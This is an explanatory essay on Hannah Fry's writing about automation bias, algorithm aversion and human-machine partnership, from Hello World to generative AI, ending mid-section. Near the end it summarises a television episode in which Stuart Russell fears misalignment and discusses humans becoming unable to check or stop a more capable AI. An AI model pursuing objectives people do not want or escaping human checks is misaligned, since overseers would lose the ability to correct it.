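# Hannah Fry on automation bias and human-machine partnership, from Hello World to generative AI

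## Hannah Fry and the research on trusting machines before 2018

Hannah Fry is a British mathematician and broadcaster who has written and spoken since 2018 about how people use algorithms. She mostly uses the word to mean software that predicts, ranks or recommends, such as a satnav or a program that helps a judge decide on bail. In her book *Hello World* (2018), she argued that people obey such software when they should not but also dismiss it after a single mistake, and that designers should allow for both failings. Psychologists had been running experiments on these failings since the 1990s.

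Fry earned a doctorate in fluid dynamics and worked on aerodynamics in motor sport before joining University College London (UCL), where she became Professor of the Mathematics of Cities. There she used mathematical models to study patterns in urban life, from shopping and transport to crime and riots. In January 2025 she became Cambridge's first Professor of the Public Understanding of Mathematics. The university announced the post in *Hannah Fry joins Cambridge as Professor of the Public Understanding of Mathematics*, and has since reported that she won the Leelavati Prize, which the International Congress of Mathematicians gives for raising public awareness of mathematics. She has also made many BBC documentaries and radio series, and she gave the Royal Institution's Christmas Lectures in 2019.

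Fry also presents Google DeepMind's *The Podcast*, a series about artificial intelligence. According to its credits, Google DeepMind, which is Google's AI laboratory, commissioned the series. She has also advised the laboratory, according to BBC Radio 4's *Hannah Fry on the power and perils of big data*. Her working relationship with a company whose technology she discusses is a reason to check her more favourable judgements of AI against sources that have no such tie.

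### The London riots and the Berlin audience

The book began with a piece of police research. After rioting, looting and arson spread through London in the summer of 2011, Fry and her colleagues worked with the Metropolitan Police on a record of every arrest connected with the riots, including where each suspect lived and where the offence took place. University College London's *2011 London riots* describes the model that Fry and the mathematician Steven Bishop built in 2012. It had three stages:

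- Equations from epidemiology represented the idea of rioting as something that spreads from person to person, like an infection.
- Equations for the flow of shoppers' spending represented how rioters converged on particular parts of the city.
- Lotka-Volterra equations, which ecologists use for predators and prey, represented the interaction between rioters and police.

The model reproduced many of the patterns in the data and identified the most susceptible areas. Police could in principle use it to test tactics on a simulated riot. Fry and a team of computer scientists also turned the model into a game for public events, where players arranged Lego police cars on a projected map of London to limit the damage.

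Fry presented this work in Berlin on 8 May 2014, according to the programme of the conference re:publica (2014), although BBC Radio 4 dates the lecture to 2018. The organisers' notice, re:publica's *#rp14 speaker* (2014), had presented her results as an aid to future police deployments. In an interview, Nautilus' *We Need an FDA For Algorithms*, Fry recalled that audience members objected to this use, asking how she could morally justify an algorithm that the police might one day use to suppress peaceful demonstrations. She said she was "kind of ashamed" that the question had not occurred to her.

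The audience's second complaint was about the data. According to *Contagion* (2021), a blog post that follows the recording of the talk, one person asked whether arrests could show who the rioters really were, since sociologists have found that police arrest people from underprivileged groups more often. This is a serious objection to the model. The UCL team had found that rioters came mostly from some of the poorest parts of London, but arrest records cannot separate where rioters lived from where police looked for them. Fry agreed in Berlin that handing too much control to technology was frightening, but maintained that studying people's behaviour on a large scale could still help in designing a society.

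Before the Berlin talk, Fry had met youth workers, teachers and former gang members in the affected areas, and had spent a £1,000 prize on a short film about young people in deprived parts of London. She had thought about the people in her data, but not about who would use the model and for what. By 2018, in a talk that *Contagion* quotes, she was telling audiences that nobody can judge algorithms without considering "how they are actually going to be used by people". The result then depends on both the accuracy of the software and the behaviour of the person who receives its output.

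### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough, even when other evidence contradicts it. Fry usually calls it over-trust, and told Nautilus that it was a "very human habit". *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared people's errors on a simulated flight task with and without a computer that monitored the instruments and recommended actions.

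Skitka describes the experiment in *Automation*, a report to NASA. Eighty undergraduates each completed eight simulated flight trials of a little over eight minutes. They used a joystick to follow a moving target while watching a set of gauges and a map. When a gauge entered its red zone, or the aircraft passed a marked point on the map, they had to press the right button. There were 100 such events. Half of the students also had an automated aid that announced events and recommended responses. The experimenters told these students that the aid could fail and that the gauges and map were always correct. The aid gave no prompt for six events, and for six others it gave a prompt that the instruments contradicted.

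The experiment measured two kinds of error:

- **Omission errors**, where a person misses a problem because the machine has not flagged it. Students with the aid missed 2.44 of the six unprompted events on average, or 41%. Students without it missed 0.18 of the same six, or 3%.
- **Commission errors**, where a person follows a machine's instruction without checking it, or in spite of contrary evidence. Students with the aid followed 3.92 of the six false prompts on average, or 65%. Almost a quarter of them followed all six.

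The students underestimated the aid, guessing that it caught about 81% of events when it caught 94%, so blind faith in it does not explain these figures. Those who saw the aid as taking over responsibility for the gauges and map made more errors of both kinds. In an interview for Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), Skitka attributed the effect partly to a liking for shortcuts. The article also describes people making less effort when they share a task, and treating the computer as an authority.

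According to the abstract of the 1999 paper, students without the aid did better than those with it. That is true of the events the aid missed, where students with the aid did much worse. Over all 100 events, Skitka's report gives the opposite result, with students averaging 88.67 correct responses with the aid and 83.68 without it.

Button-pressing experiments with undergraduates are weak evidence of how airline crews behave, but Aviation Today also describes a simulator trial with professional pilots. Nearly all of them shut down an engine in response to a false fire warning, although they had five other indicators of fire available. In a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots said that such a warning was not enough on its own to diagnose a fire. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of the experimental literature, found that both experts and novices monitored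 automated systems less well when other tasks competed for their attention, and that simple practice did not prevent this.

Skitka's group also tested some obvious remedies on 144 more students, working alone or in pairs. Neither kind of error was affected by adding a second crew member, displaying the word "Verify" beside each prompt, or instructing people that they must check. Training that explained automation bias itself reduced commission errors from 3.84 out of six under the ordinary instructions to 2.59, but left omission errors unchanged. Telling people to be careful achieved little, which favours Fry's view that over-trust is a problem for designers to solve, although the one design change in the experiment, the "Verify" label, also failed.

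### Algorithm aversion

The opposite error is algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when it is more accurate than a person's, especially after seeing the machine err. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey introduced the term in *Algorithm Aversion* (2015). They give the example of a driver who leaves the usual route on a hunch and arrives 20 minutes late. Most drivers would shrug this off, but many would hesitate to trust a satnav again if it had made the same mistake.

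Dietvorst and colleagues ran five studies with more than 2,300 participants in total. In the first, 361 people played business school admissions officers. They saw real applications from past students and predicted how well each student had done. A statistical model made predictions from the same information. The researchers randomly divided participants into four groups. Before the main task, one group made 15 practice forecasts and saw how accurate they were, another saw the model's forecasts and results, a third did both, and the fourth did neither. Everyone then chose whether to be paid for their own forecasts or the model's on ten more applicants, at a dollar for each forecast within five percentiles of the correct answer.

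The model was the better bet in every group and every study. People's forecasts had 15 to 29% more error than the model's on the business school task, and 90 to 97% more on a second task, ranking American states by airline passengers. Yet people who had seen the model perform chose it less often than people who had not. Of the participants who saw both sets of forecasts, 83% saw the model do better than the human, and they too were less willing to bet on it.

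Lower confidence in the model may explain this. In the first study, people who had seen no forecasts rated their confidence in the model at 3.04 out of 5 on average, compared with 2.49 among those who had seen its forecasts. Watching a human make larger mistakes did not consistently lower confidence in the human.

The effect varied in size and was sometimes modest. In one of the airline studies, among people who believed the model was more likely than they were to make a perfect forecast, 63% bet on the model if they had not seen it perform and 55% if they had. In the smaller airline study, the drop among people who had seen the model win was too small to rule out chance. Dietvorst and colleagues also acknowledged that some participants avoided the model without having seen it err, so seeing it err cannot be the whole cause. Their follow-up, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons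 and Massey, 2016), reported that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts, even slightly.

### When people prefer the algorithm

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) found in *Algorithm appreciation*, published the year after Fry's book, that people favored advice from machines in several settings. They asked 202 people to guess a man's weight from a photograph, gave them all the same advice of 163 pounds (he weighed 164), and let them guess again. Some participants read that the advice came from an algorithm, and others that it was the average guess of earlier participants.

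The researchers measured how far each person moved towards the advice:

weight on advice = (second guess − first guess) ÷ (advice − first guess)

A score of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it completely. Someone who first guesses 183 pounds and then 174 has moved 9 of the 20 pounds towards the advice of 163, and scores 0.45. The average score was also 0.45 for people who thought the advice came from an algorithm, compared with 0.30 for those who thought it came from other people. The same preference appeared when participants forecast the chart positions of songs (0.37 against 0.21) and when they predicted whether one stranger would be attracted to another (0.38 against 0.26). When another group could choose advice from an algorithm or from another participant, 75% chose the algorithm. Logg and colleagues also asked 119 researchers to predict the result of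 the attraction study, and on average the researchers expected algorithm aversion.

The two sets of findings are compatible. Logg and colleagues point out that in the 2015 experiments, participants who had seen no forecasts chose the model more often than the human. People seem to start out fairly willing to trust algorithms and to lose confidence when they see one fail. They are also less willing to choose an algorithm over their own judgement than over a stranger's. In most of the 2015 studies, the alternative was their own judgement. People who made forecasts for a living gave algorithmic advice less weight than lay people did, and were less accurate as a result.

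People can also prefer algorithms without over-trusting them. The participants who guessed the man's weight moved less than halfway towards advice that was almost exactly right, so even those who favoured the algorithm would have done better to follow it more closely.

### When a person improves on the machine

Both errors matter when a person checks a machine's work. In an invented example, a machine gives the right answer in 90 of 100 cases, and a person reviews all 100 and can overrule it. If the person corrects 4 of the machine's 10 errors but also overrules 6 right answers, the pair finishes with 90 + 4 − 6 = 88 right answers, which is worse than the machine alone. If the person corrects the same 4 errors and overrules only 1 right answer, the pair finishes with 93.

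The pair beats the machine only if corrections outnumber spoiled answers. A reviewer who accepts everything leaves the score at 90, so complete automation bias wastes the review without taking the pair below the machine. Algorithm aversion can take it below, because each needless overruling costs a right answer. (The sum treats all errors as equally costly, which in a hospital or a cockpit they are not.)

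The same calculation can be done with Skitka's averages. The automated aid was right on 88 of the 100 events. If any response to an unprompted event counts as a correction, students corrected 5.64 of the aid's 12 failures, but they made errors on 4.97 of the 88 events it got right. They therefore got 88.67 events right, less than one more than the aid alone.

Whether a person should overrule a machine depends on what information they have that the machine lacks. Skitka's students had gauges that were always correct, so they should have overruled the aid whenever the gauges contradicted it. The would-be admissions officers had only the information that the model already used, and their forecasts were much less accurate than the model's (a correlation with the real results of 0.16, against 0.53), so overruling it would mostly have made good forecasts worse.

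## Hello World in 2018: over-trust, rejection and design for human error

*Hello World*, published in September 2018, has seven chapters, on power, data, justice, medicine, cars, crime and art. Fry argues mostly through stories, and Demming (2018), reviewing the book for Physics World, thought it read more like an anthology of anecdotes about algorithms. Fry summed up the problem in a radio interview, Science Friday's *The Algorithms Around Us* (2018), saying that people trust what a machine tells them too much but are also "very good at dismissing any machine that makes any kind of mistake".

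### Jones, Kasparov and Brooks

Fry's Guardian article that month, *We hold people with power to account. Why not algorithms?*, opens with the story of a driver called Robert Jones. He was passing through Todmorden in West Yorkshire when his fuel light came on, and his satnav showed what looked like a short cut up the side of the valley. The road grew steeper and narrower, then turned into a dirt track. Jones kept going until his BMW hit a wooden fence at the edge of a 100-foot drop. "It kept insisting the path was a road," he told the Halifax Courier. "So I just trusted it."

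Jones made what Skitka's group called a commission error by following a machine's instruction against the evidence in front of him. Fry wrote that almost anyone could have made the same mistake, but the case cannot show that. A newspaper reported it because it was unusual, and nobody counted the drivers who turned back when they saw the dirt track. A driver explaining a crash also has a reason to blame the satnav. The evidence that such errors are common comes from experiments like Skitka's.

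The book opens with Garry Kasparov, the world chess champion, who lost a match to IBM's computer Deep Blue in May 1997. In *How Did A Computer Beat A Chess Grandmaster?*, an extract from the book, Fry explains that IBM's engineers programmed the machine to sometimes wait after it finished calculating, occasionally for several minutes. The delays made Kasparov think it was struggling. He won the first game. In the second, he set a trap that every watching expert expected the computer to fall into, but it blocked his queen. Kasparov resigned when he could have fought for a draw. He drew the next three games and lost the sixth, and Deep Blue won the match 3½ to 2½.

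Fry thinks Kasparov underestimated Deep Blue and then became afraid of it. She told Simon Worrall, in *Computers tell us who to date, who to jail* (2018), that most people accept he was still the better player. Kasparov's own accounts only partly support her view. He wrote in 2017 that he had worried so much about what Deep Blue might be able to do that he failed to see how badly he was playing. But in *The Chess Master and the Computer*, published in The New York Review of Books, he described a machine that examined 200 million possible moves a second and won by "brute number-crunching force".

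Nobody can tell from the match how much Kasparov's nerves mattered, because it can't be replayed with him calmer. Deep Blue was also his opponent and gave him no advice to accept or reject, so the case only loosely fits automation bias or algorithm aversion. Still, Kasparov both overestimated and underestimated the same machine within two games.

Christopher Drew Brooks was 19 when a court in Virginia convicted him of the statutory rape of a 14-year-old girl. Fry describes the relationship as consensual, although the girl was under age. Software used to assess his risk of reoffending gave a lot of weight to age, and it rated him a high risk because he was already committing sexual offences at 19. Fry told Worrall that the software recommended about 18 months in jail and that Brooks received a longer sentence because of it. If he had been 36, 22 years older than the girl, the same software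 would have rated him a low risk and he would have avoided jail.

Fry called this illogical, but it may make sense as a prediction. If young offenders do reoffend more often, a score that counts youth against people will be more accurate. But a sentence also has to reflect how serious the crime was, which a forecast of reoffending does not measure. A judge could therefore go wrong by following even a perfectly accurate score.

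Fry said that judges had failed to overrule the software in many similar cases. One case cannot establish that, or show what sentence Brooks would have received without the score. To find out, researchers would have to compare large numbers of sentences passed with and without a score.

### Where Fry would hand over control

Fry did not think people should always keep the final say. She told Science Friday that people sometimes simply want the most accurate prediction, and that they should give an algorithm some control if it can be shown to predict better than a person, which she called "quite a big if". Her example was software that looks for tumours on biopsy slides. She wanted much more caution in criminal justice.

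The medicine chapter describes a contest between pathologists and software. Fry reports that the algorithm found 92.4% of cancers but also produced many false positives, according to Cox's (2020) review, *An Algorithmic Page Turner*, in the British Journal of General Practice. The percentage matches the main result of *Detecting Cancer Metastases on Gigapixel Pathology Images* by Liu, Gadepalli and colleagues (2017), almost all of whom worked at Google. They used images from Camelyon16, a 2016 contest that tested whether software could find breast cancer that had spread to the lymph nodes. Their software divided each image into small patches, estimated the probability of a tumour in each one, and built a map of the slide from the results.

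The software found 92.4% of the tumours at a setting that averaged eight false alarms per healthy slide. A pathologist who spent 30 hours on the test slides found about 73% of the tumours and raised no false alarms. The software was therefore better at finding small tumours, but it flagged healthy tissue far more often. It did about as well as the pathologist at judging whether a slide contained any cancer.

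In *Deep Learning for Identifying Metastatic Breast Cancer*, Wang, Khosla and colleagues (2016) reported the results of combining the two. Their software had won the contest. They scored it using AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen cancerous slide gets a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect system gives 1.

| Who judged the slides | AUC | Chance of ranking a pair wrongly (1 − AUC) |
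|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 0.925 | 7.5% |
| Pathologist alone | 0.966 | 3.4% |
| Both together | 0.995 | 0.5% |

Wang and colleagues call the last column an error rate, and calculate that adding the software cut the pathologist's error rate by about 85%. This is the rate of wrongly ordered pairs, not the share of patients who would get a wrong diagnosis. The reduction was large because the software and the pathologist tended to make different mistakes.

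These figures are good evidence that the pathologist and the software have complementary strengths, but weaker evidence for a working partnership, because only one pathologist took part and the researchers merged the two sets of predictions afterwards. The pathologist judged the slides without seeing the software's output, so could not accept a false alarm or dismiss a correct warning. In a hospital, a pathologist would see the output and could make either error.

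The contest also supports Fry's point about the workload of pathologists who look at "hundreds of these slides every single day". According to the review article *Value of Artificial Intelligence in Evaluating Lymph Node Metastases*, the best algorithm was clearly better at finding small tumours than 11 pathologists working under a time limit, with an AUC of 0.994 against their average of 0.810. It did not beat pathologists with no time limit.

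### Why she would keep algorithms in court

Fry told Nautilus that she was "broadly in favor" of courtroom algorithms despite the Brooks case. If software that helps decide on bail has a fault, someone can adjust it. Judges are much harder to correct because they cannot accurately explain how they reach their decisions.

The book gives some evidence for this. In passages that a reader copied out in *Hello World Notes*, Fry writes that psychologists have found that judges deciding on bail go down a list of warning flags, such as past convictions or a request from the prosecution, and refuse bail when one comes up, rather than weighing up the whole case. Judges are also prone to anchoring, where a number they have just heard pulls their own estimate towards it, and they pass longer sentences when the prosecutor asks for them. A risk score is also a number that a judge sees before deciding,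 so anchoring could have affected Brooks's sentence.

The best-known fault that Fry discussed with Worrall was in COMPAS, a risk score that American courts use. In 2016, the investigative news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS was more likely to wrongly rate black defendants as high risk than white defendants.

For Fry, the advantage of software is that people can measure a fault like this and then decide what to change. But they can only do so if they can examine the software, which took years in one case she describes in her Guardian article. In 2012, Idaho's Department of Health and Welfare began using a "budget tool" to calculate how much support disabled residents should receive. It cut the care budgets of 16 people by several thousand dollars each, while others in a similar position received more. It took a class action and four years to get the tool examined. Its data was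 full of errors, and the court ruled its decisions unconstitutional.

Adjusting the software may also leave the data unchanged. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at the University of Utah who appeared with Fry on Science Friday, pointed out that courts want to know who will commit another crime, but the records show who the police arrested again. A system built on those records predicts arrests rather than crimes. Fry agreed and said that a history of arrests would carry "centuries of bias" into an algorithm.

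### Designing for human error

In her remedies, Fry assumes that algorithms will always make some mistakes and that people will keep trusting them too much. She told Nautilus that it is "not on us to change that as the users", and that designers should make algorithms fit the way people already think. She compared this with the first iPhone, which she admired because its designers built it around how people really behave. Owners of older phones had been expected to get used to awkward keyboards.

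Fry suggested that software should show how uncertain its answers are. IBM's Watson, the computer that won the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, gave its three best answers and a confidence rating for each. She thought that a satnav which offers three routes, with the pros and cons of each, is less likely to get a driver into trouble than one that gives a single instruction.

This only works if the confidence rating is low when the software is likely to be wrong. Jones's satnav treated a dirt track as a road, and might have recommended it with complete confidence. A display of uncertainty can also mislead people, as Deep Blue's delays misled Kasparov. Watson competed as a contestant itself, so its success on television does not show that people make better decisions when they see a ranked list. Later that year, Fry noted in her Prospect article *Beware the perils of artificial intelligence* that Watson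 had recommended "unsafe and incorrect" cancer treatments.

Fry's argument about cars is stronger. She described two ways of building a driverless car. In one, the software drives and a person takes over in an emergency. In the other, the person drives and the software takes over when it detects an imminent crash. She preferred to leave the person driving, because people are bad at staying alert when they have nothing to do and at doing something complicated without warning, while computers can monitor a road indefinitely and react at once.

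The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge had set out the underlying problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Designers automate a job because they consider people unreliable, but they leave people to do whatever the designers could not automate. The operator then has to watch a system that hardly ever fails, which nobody can do attentively for long, and take over when it does fail. By then the operator is out of practice, and the situation is probably unusual and demands more skill than normal. More reliable automation can make the problem worse, because the operator gets less practice and has less reason to pay attention.

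Bainbridge's reasoning explains why telling drivers to concentrate is not enough. Companies were nevertheless testing cars with human back-up drivers on public roads in 2018, when one of Uber's test cars killed a pedestrian. Fry's preferred design also has disadvantages. It does not help people who cannot drive, and drivers who expect the software to rescue them may take more risks.

Fry also proposes in the book that automatic systems should be as easy to challenge as they are to introduce, and should explain their decisions as well as announce them. When Fry appeared on Science Friday, a commercial driver called Simeon phoned in. A former employer had reported some scratches on his vehicle as an unreported accident, and for years he could not find work or understand why. Fry replied that information in a computer takes on an "air of authority" that makes it almost impossible to dispute.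 A right of appeal would not have helped Simeon until he found out about the record, so it would have to come with a duty to tell people what data a decision is based on.

Her last proposal was a government regulator for algorithms, similar to the US Food and Drug Administration, which decides whether medicines can go on sale. People once sold any coloured liquid as medicine, she said, and companies were now doing the same with software. She told Nautilus about a chief executive who claimed his system could find a single word in a film script that would increase the film's takings if changed. When she asked for evidence, he said a film series had dropped a star on the system's advice. Fry pointed out that this only proved people believed the system. Ordinary people cannot check such claims, and she did not think a voluntary code would work, so she wanted experts to judge whether an algorithm's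 benefits outweigh its harms.

The comparison with medicines overlooks how people use an algorithm. The effect of a risk score depends on what judges do with it, so a regulator that tested only its accuracy could approve a tool that makes sentencing worse. Venkatasubramanian similarly said on the programme that evaluating an algorithm is not enough without evaluating its effect on the system around it. Fry also said that the experts would work "behind closed doors" to protect companies' intellectual property. This secrecy is hard to reconcile with her wish for decisions that people can challenge, because the Idaho residents won only after they had forced the tool's disclosure.

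In the Guardian, Fry suggested that regulation could start from five questions the British politician Tony Benn used to ask powerful people: what power they had, where they got it, in whose interests they used it, to whom they were accountable, and how people could get rid of them.

Fry was not entirely consistent about who should do this work. She told Nautilus that it fell to designers, but she ends the book by urging readers to question machines' decisions, ask who benefits and refuse to become complacent, a job that "rests squarely on our shoulders". This is sensible advice for citizens, who can press governments and companies for better systems. It is much less promising for a driver or judge in the middle of a decision, because neither instructions to check nor simple practice helped much in the experiments on automation bias.

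### Centaur chess and the industry's framing

According to Kara.Reviews' *Review of Hello World*, Fry returns to Kasparov at the end of the book. After his defeat, he promoted "advanced" or "centaur" chess, in which a human and a computer play as a team against another such pair. In an interview with The World (2018), Kasparov said that the computer contributes calculation and the human contributes intuition, and that the same arrangement could work in medicine and manufacturing. Fry took this as her model. She told Worrall that the discussion should be about a partnership that makes the most of each other's strengths, rather than about humans versus machines.

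Chess has turned out to be a poor example of human-machine partnership. Kasparov told The World that computers were already unbeatable by the time he retired. They have improved greatly since, and even a very strong player now has little to add. If a program finds the best move in 99 positions out of 100, its human partner can improve only one of its moves and may replace good ones with worse. The player also sees only the same board as the computer, whereas a doctor who has examined a patient may have information that the software lacks. Partnership could therefore last longer in medicine than it did in chess.

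A broader objection is that Fry accepts the technology industry's view of the future and asks only how people should adapt. One edition's subtitle ends "Why We Should Learn to Live with It". On medical records, Fry writes that people will need to hand their data to companies rich enough to do the difficult work, and asks whether they are prepared to take the risk. She does not consider there whether a public health service could do the work instead. The word "partnership" can also mislead, because patients and defendants usually have no say in choosing the machine.

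The objection is only partly fair. Fry wanted government to regulate these companies and called the people behind the film-script software "complete charlatans", and Demming thought the book gave less space to successes than to failures. Fry deliberately chose a middle position. At a 2018 talk at the Royal Society of Arts, which DataIQ reported, someone asked how her book compared with Cathy O'Neil's *Weapons of Math Destruction*, which concentrates on the harm algorithms do. Fry said O'Neil's book was needed, but her own was "much more measured" because algorithms could also bring enormous benefits.

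### AI as computational statistics

Fry was more sceptical about the industry's claims to have built intelligent machines. In her Prospect article, she wrote that AI was "merely a revolution in computational statistics", and that statistics always leaves some chance of error. She cited an American Civil Liberties Union test that used Amazon's facial recognition software to compare 535 members of Congress with 25,000 police photographs. The software wrongly matched 28 members, about one in 19. At a trade show that year, according to Computer Weekly's *Blind faith in AI risks flawed decisions*, she showed the audience a Microsoft system that had detected cows in a landscape with no animals.

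The phrase was a useful corrective to the kind of awe that had unsettled Kasparov, but Fry did not always follow it herself. In the chess chapter she credits Deep Blue with an "understanding of the human mind", although IBM's engineers had come up with the delays.

She also concluded that fear of evil AI was premature. At the Royal Society of Arts she repeated the computer scientist Andrew Ng's comparison of this fear to worrying about overcrowding on Mars, and added that nobody had yet replicated even the brain of a worm. An audience member objected that many AI researchers rejected Ng's comparison and were worried about faulty software rather than evil software. Fry answered that people who say such things may have an ulterior motive, since companies profit when the public believes that powerful AI is close.

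That may be true of some of them, but it doesn't show that they are wrong. The worm is also a poor measure, because Deep Blue beat the world chess champion without copying anybody's brain. The questioner's concern was also close to Fry's own, since Idaho's budget tool did its damage through bad data and calculations, without evil intent.

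## 2019 to 2024: the partnership argument from courtroom software to chatbots

After *Hello World*, Fry took her argument to business audiences. In early 2020 she spoke in London at a conference held by Fractal, a technology company. The European Commission had just published a white paper on AI that put human oversight first among its requirements, and Fry doubted that oversight would be enough. "You cannot trust people," she said, according to MacSurfer's *AI's big problem*, a copy of ZDNet's report on the talk. She gave the example of three Japanese tourists who drove into the sea off Australia because their satnav did not account for the nine miles of water between the mainland and the island they wanted to visit.

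### A rule for overruling machines

Fry concluded from this, in the report's paraphrase, that we should use algorithms only where we can trust humans to overrule them when necessary. This rule makes more sense if people's reliability depends on the job that designers give them. If people could never be trusted, it would forbid almost every algorithm, which Fry can't have meant, because she also spoke of huge benefits for healthcare. A driver choosing between three satnav routes can easily reject a bad one, but Fry said that a back-up driver stepping in to overrule a self-driving car was "not something that's going to happen".

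Even so, the rule is stricter than her position in 2018, when she was willing to give an algorithm some control if it predicted better than a person.

Fry's example of a good partnership was cancer diagnosis. Sensitivity is the share of tumours that a test finds, and specificity is the share of healthy samples that it correctly clears. Fry called people "rubbish" at sensitivity but thought specificity was their "superpower", and she described algorithms as "ultra-sensitive". Aeon had already used the same pairing to introduce her 2018 Royal Institution lecture.

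Combining the two strengths does not always find more tumours. Suppose software flags 92 of 100 tumours and a doctor checks only what it flags. The pathologist in Google's study found about 73 of every 100 tumours unaided. A doctor who recognised flagged tumours at that rate would confirm about 67 of the 92, compared with 73 when working alone. The partnership finds more tumours than the doctor alone only if a flag makes a tumour easier to recognise, which is plausible when the tumour is tiny and the doctor would not otherwise have looked at that part of the slide.

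### Peter's blood test and Kahneman's recruits

Fry made a fuller case in an undated article, written in 2020 or later, for the magazine of the data software company Qlik. In it, she contrasts two stories.

In 2005, an 80-year-old man whom Fry calls Peter went into hospital with pneumonia. A duplicate of his barcoded wristband ended up on a diabetic man, whose glucose reading went automatically into Peter's notes. An intern saw the reading and began to order 10 units of insulin, which Fry says would almost certainly have killed Peter. A more senior doctor noticed that Peter had no diagnosis or symptoms of diabetes and repeated the test.

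The second story is about the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, whom the Israeli army once asked to predict which recruits would make good commanders. He watched groups of recruits try to cross a wall with a plank and was confident in his judgements, but when he checked them against results in officer training, they were worthless. He then wrote a questionnaire that scored particular qualities, such as a sense of duty. It worked so well that, according to Fry, the army still uses it. She concluded that "letting people have a final say will likely lead to more errors".

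That conclusion is hard to reconcile with her 2020 rule that people should always be able to overrule the machine. Fry answers that people understand context but are inconsistent, while machines are consistent but don't understand what they are deciding, so a good system uses both. She does not explain how to tell in advance whether a human veto will save a patient or make a forecast worse. Her stories suggest asking what the person knows and whether they can check it. The senior doctor knew something about Peter that contradicted the record and could easily settle the matter, whereas Kahneman had only an impression of how recruits behaved at a wall.

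Peter's case is also less clearly a victory for human judgement than Fry makes it. The intern was human too, and accepted the reading.

### From bad decisions to falling behind

OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot built on a large language model (a system trained on text to produce language), in November 2022. Fry told a London trade show in October 2023 that the underlying software had existed for some time, and that a "simple user interface" had made it available to everybody. In Startups Magazine's *Experiences such as comedy will always be human* (2023), she describes the algorithmic world as "clean and binary". That description fits a satnav better than ChatGPT, which can answer the same question differently each time. She and the comedian Dara Ó Briain, who was on stage with her, concluded that people were still in control of "intention".

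Partnership remained her theme. Twilio's *How to be human in the age of the machine*, which announced another talk that year, promised a discussion of trust and a "harmonious partnership with our digital counterparts", though the wording may be the organiser's.

Fry's emphasis had changed by July 2024. In Chartered IIA's *Interview with Professor Hannah Fry*, which promoted an internal auditors' conference where she was due to speak, she said that AI would not replace people, but that "a person with AI will replace someone without AI". She compared the moment to March 2020, when people who understood epidemiology were stocking up on tins while everyone else was still meeting friends in the pub. She considered failing to keep up a major risk in itself.

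Fry said that AI was not a deity and was good at projects with a lot of data and a clear definition of success. She thought Gemini, Google's chatbot, was no more likely to become conscious than Wikipedia. She used Gemini every day, but warned that "you need to double check what it tells you" and advised against uploading sensitive data.

In *Hello World*, Fry worried about defendants and disabled residents who suffered from decisions they had not chosen to hand to a machine. In 2024 she warned professionals about the risk of adopting AI too slowly. Her audience explains part of this change, and so does the technology, since people choose to open a chatbot but don't choose to be given a risk score. The two warnings can conflict, because workers who fear replacement have a reason to produce more with AI, and busy people check machines less carefully.

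Fry had also moved responsibility for checking from designers to users, although reminders to check did little to help the students in Skitka's experiments. Her advice is still sensible for anyone using a chatbot that makes mistakes. Her recommendation that everyone should try AI deserves some caution, given her work for Google DeepMind.

Fry's comparison with March 2020 assumes that AI was changing the auditors' work rapidly, which is what she needed to show. Epidemiologists could count infections and see how quickly they were doubling, but she gave the auditors no equivalent measure for AI.

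### The Bloomberg series and the gorillas

Fry's television work in these years included *The Future with Hannah Fry*, which Bloomberg made with Windfall Films. The second series opened on 12 September 2024 with a 24-minute episode called "Super Intelligence", according to epguides' *The Future with Hannah Fry*. Bloomberg put the episode on YouTube as *What Does the AI Boom Really Mean for Humanity?* (2024), and Recall summarises it under that title.

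The episode begins with gorillas, which shared an ancestor with humans about 10 million years ago. Humans became more intelligent, and gorillas' survival now depends largely on what humans decide. The worry is that humans could end up in the gorillas' position if they build something more intelligent than themselves.

The episode describes artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI intended to outperform humans in every domain. Many researchers define it less strictly, as AI that is about as capable as most people at most intellectual tasks. Sergey Levine, a robotics researcher, suggested that AI might reach superintelligence only when it can interact physically with the world. His robots learn by handling objects, and they predict the results of their movements before doing tasks such as placing something on a towel.

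Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher, was more worried. He feared misalignment, in which an AI pursues objectives that people do not want, and thought the money at stake might push safety aside. He called for regulation like that of the pharmaceutical industry, as Fry had for algorithms in 2018. She already knew his ideas. GetPodcast's *Rutherford and Fry on Living with AI* describes a programme she and Adam Rutherford made in response to his Reith Lectures, about whether anyone could build a machine that always shares human values.

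The episode treats such fears more seriously than Fry did in 2018, when she compared them to worrying about overcrowding on Mars. It also covers fabricated information that people believe, and wrongful arrests caused by facial recognition. Its last interviewee, the neuroscientist Ed Boyden, hopes to map the human brain and is starting with a worm. In the closing minutes, a speaker not named in Recall compares the most advanced AI to a spreadsheet. That comparison, like Fry's 2018 remark about the worm's brain, is a poor guide to what AI can do.

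Fry's case for partnership depends on people and machines each having strengths the other lacks. It would lose that basis if an AI outperformed people in every domain. If the AI could also judge when it needed help, people who overruled it would usually make its answers worse. People might still do useful work while the AI was busy with something more valuable, but only as long as the AI's time was scarce.

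There would still be a reason to keep people in charge, because a machine can be accurate and still have the wrong objective, which is dangerous. This reason fits the remark about "intention" better than it fits cancer diagnosis, because the person would be deciding what the machine is for. But that decision is of little use if people cannot check or stop the machine, just as gorillas cannot check or stop humans. The comparison is limited, though, because gorillas did not design humans, and people can still choose what to build.

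BBC Two almost certainly showed the 2024 episode in October 2026, two years late. Middleton (2026), in *BBC buys Bloomberg Original From TVF International with Hannah Fry*, reported that the BBC would show the first six episodes from 13 May 2026 and the second six in the autumn. The Irish Times' *The Future with Hannah Fry on BBC Two* (2026), a review dated 28 October, has the gorilla comparison in its headline. The broadcast is therefore not evidence of what Fry thought in 2026.

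### Do people and AI do better together?

The claim that a person with AI will replace a person without it leaves out AI working alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 comparisons from 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that had measured people alone, AI alone and the two together.

To put different tasks on one scale, they used Hedges' g:

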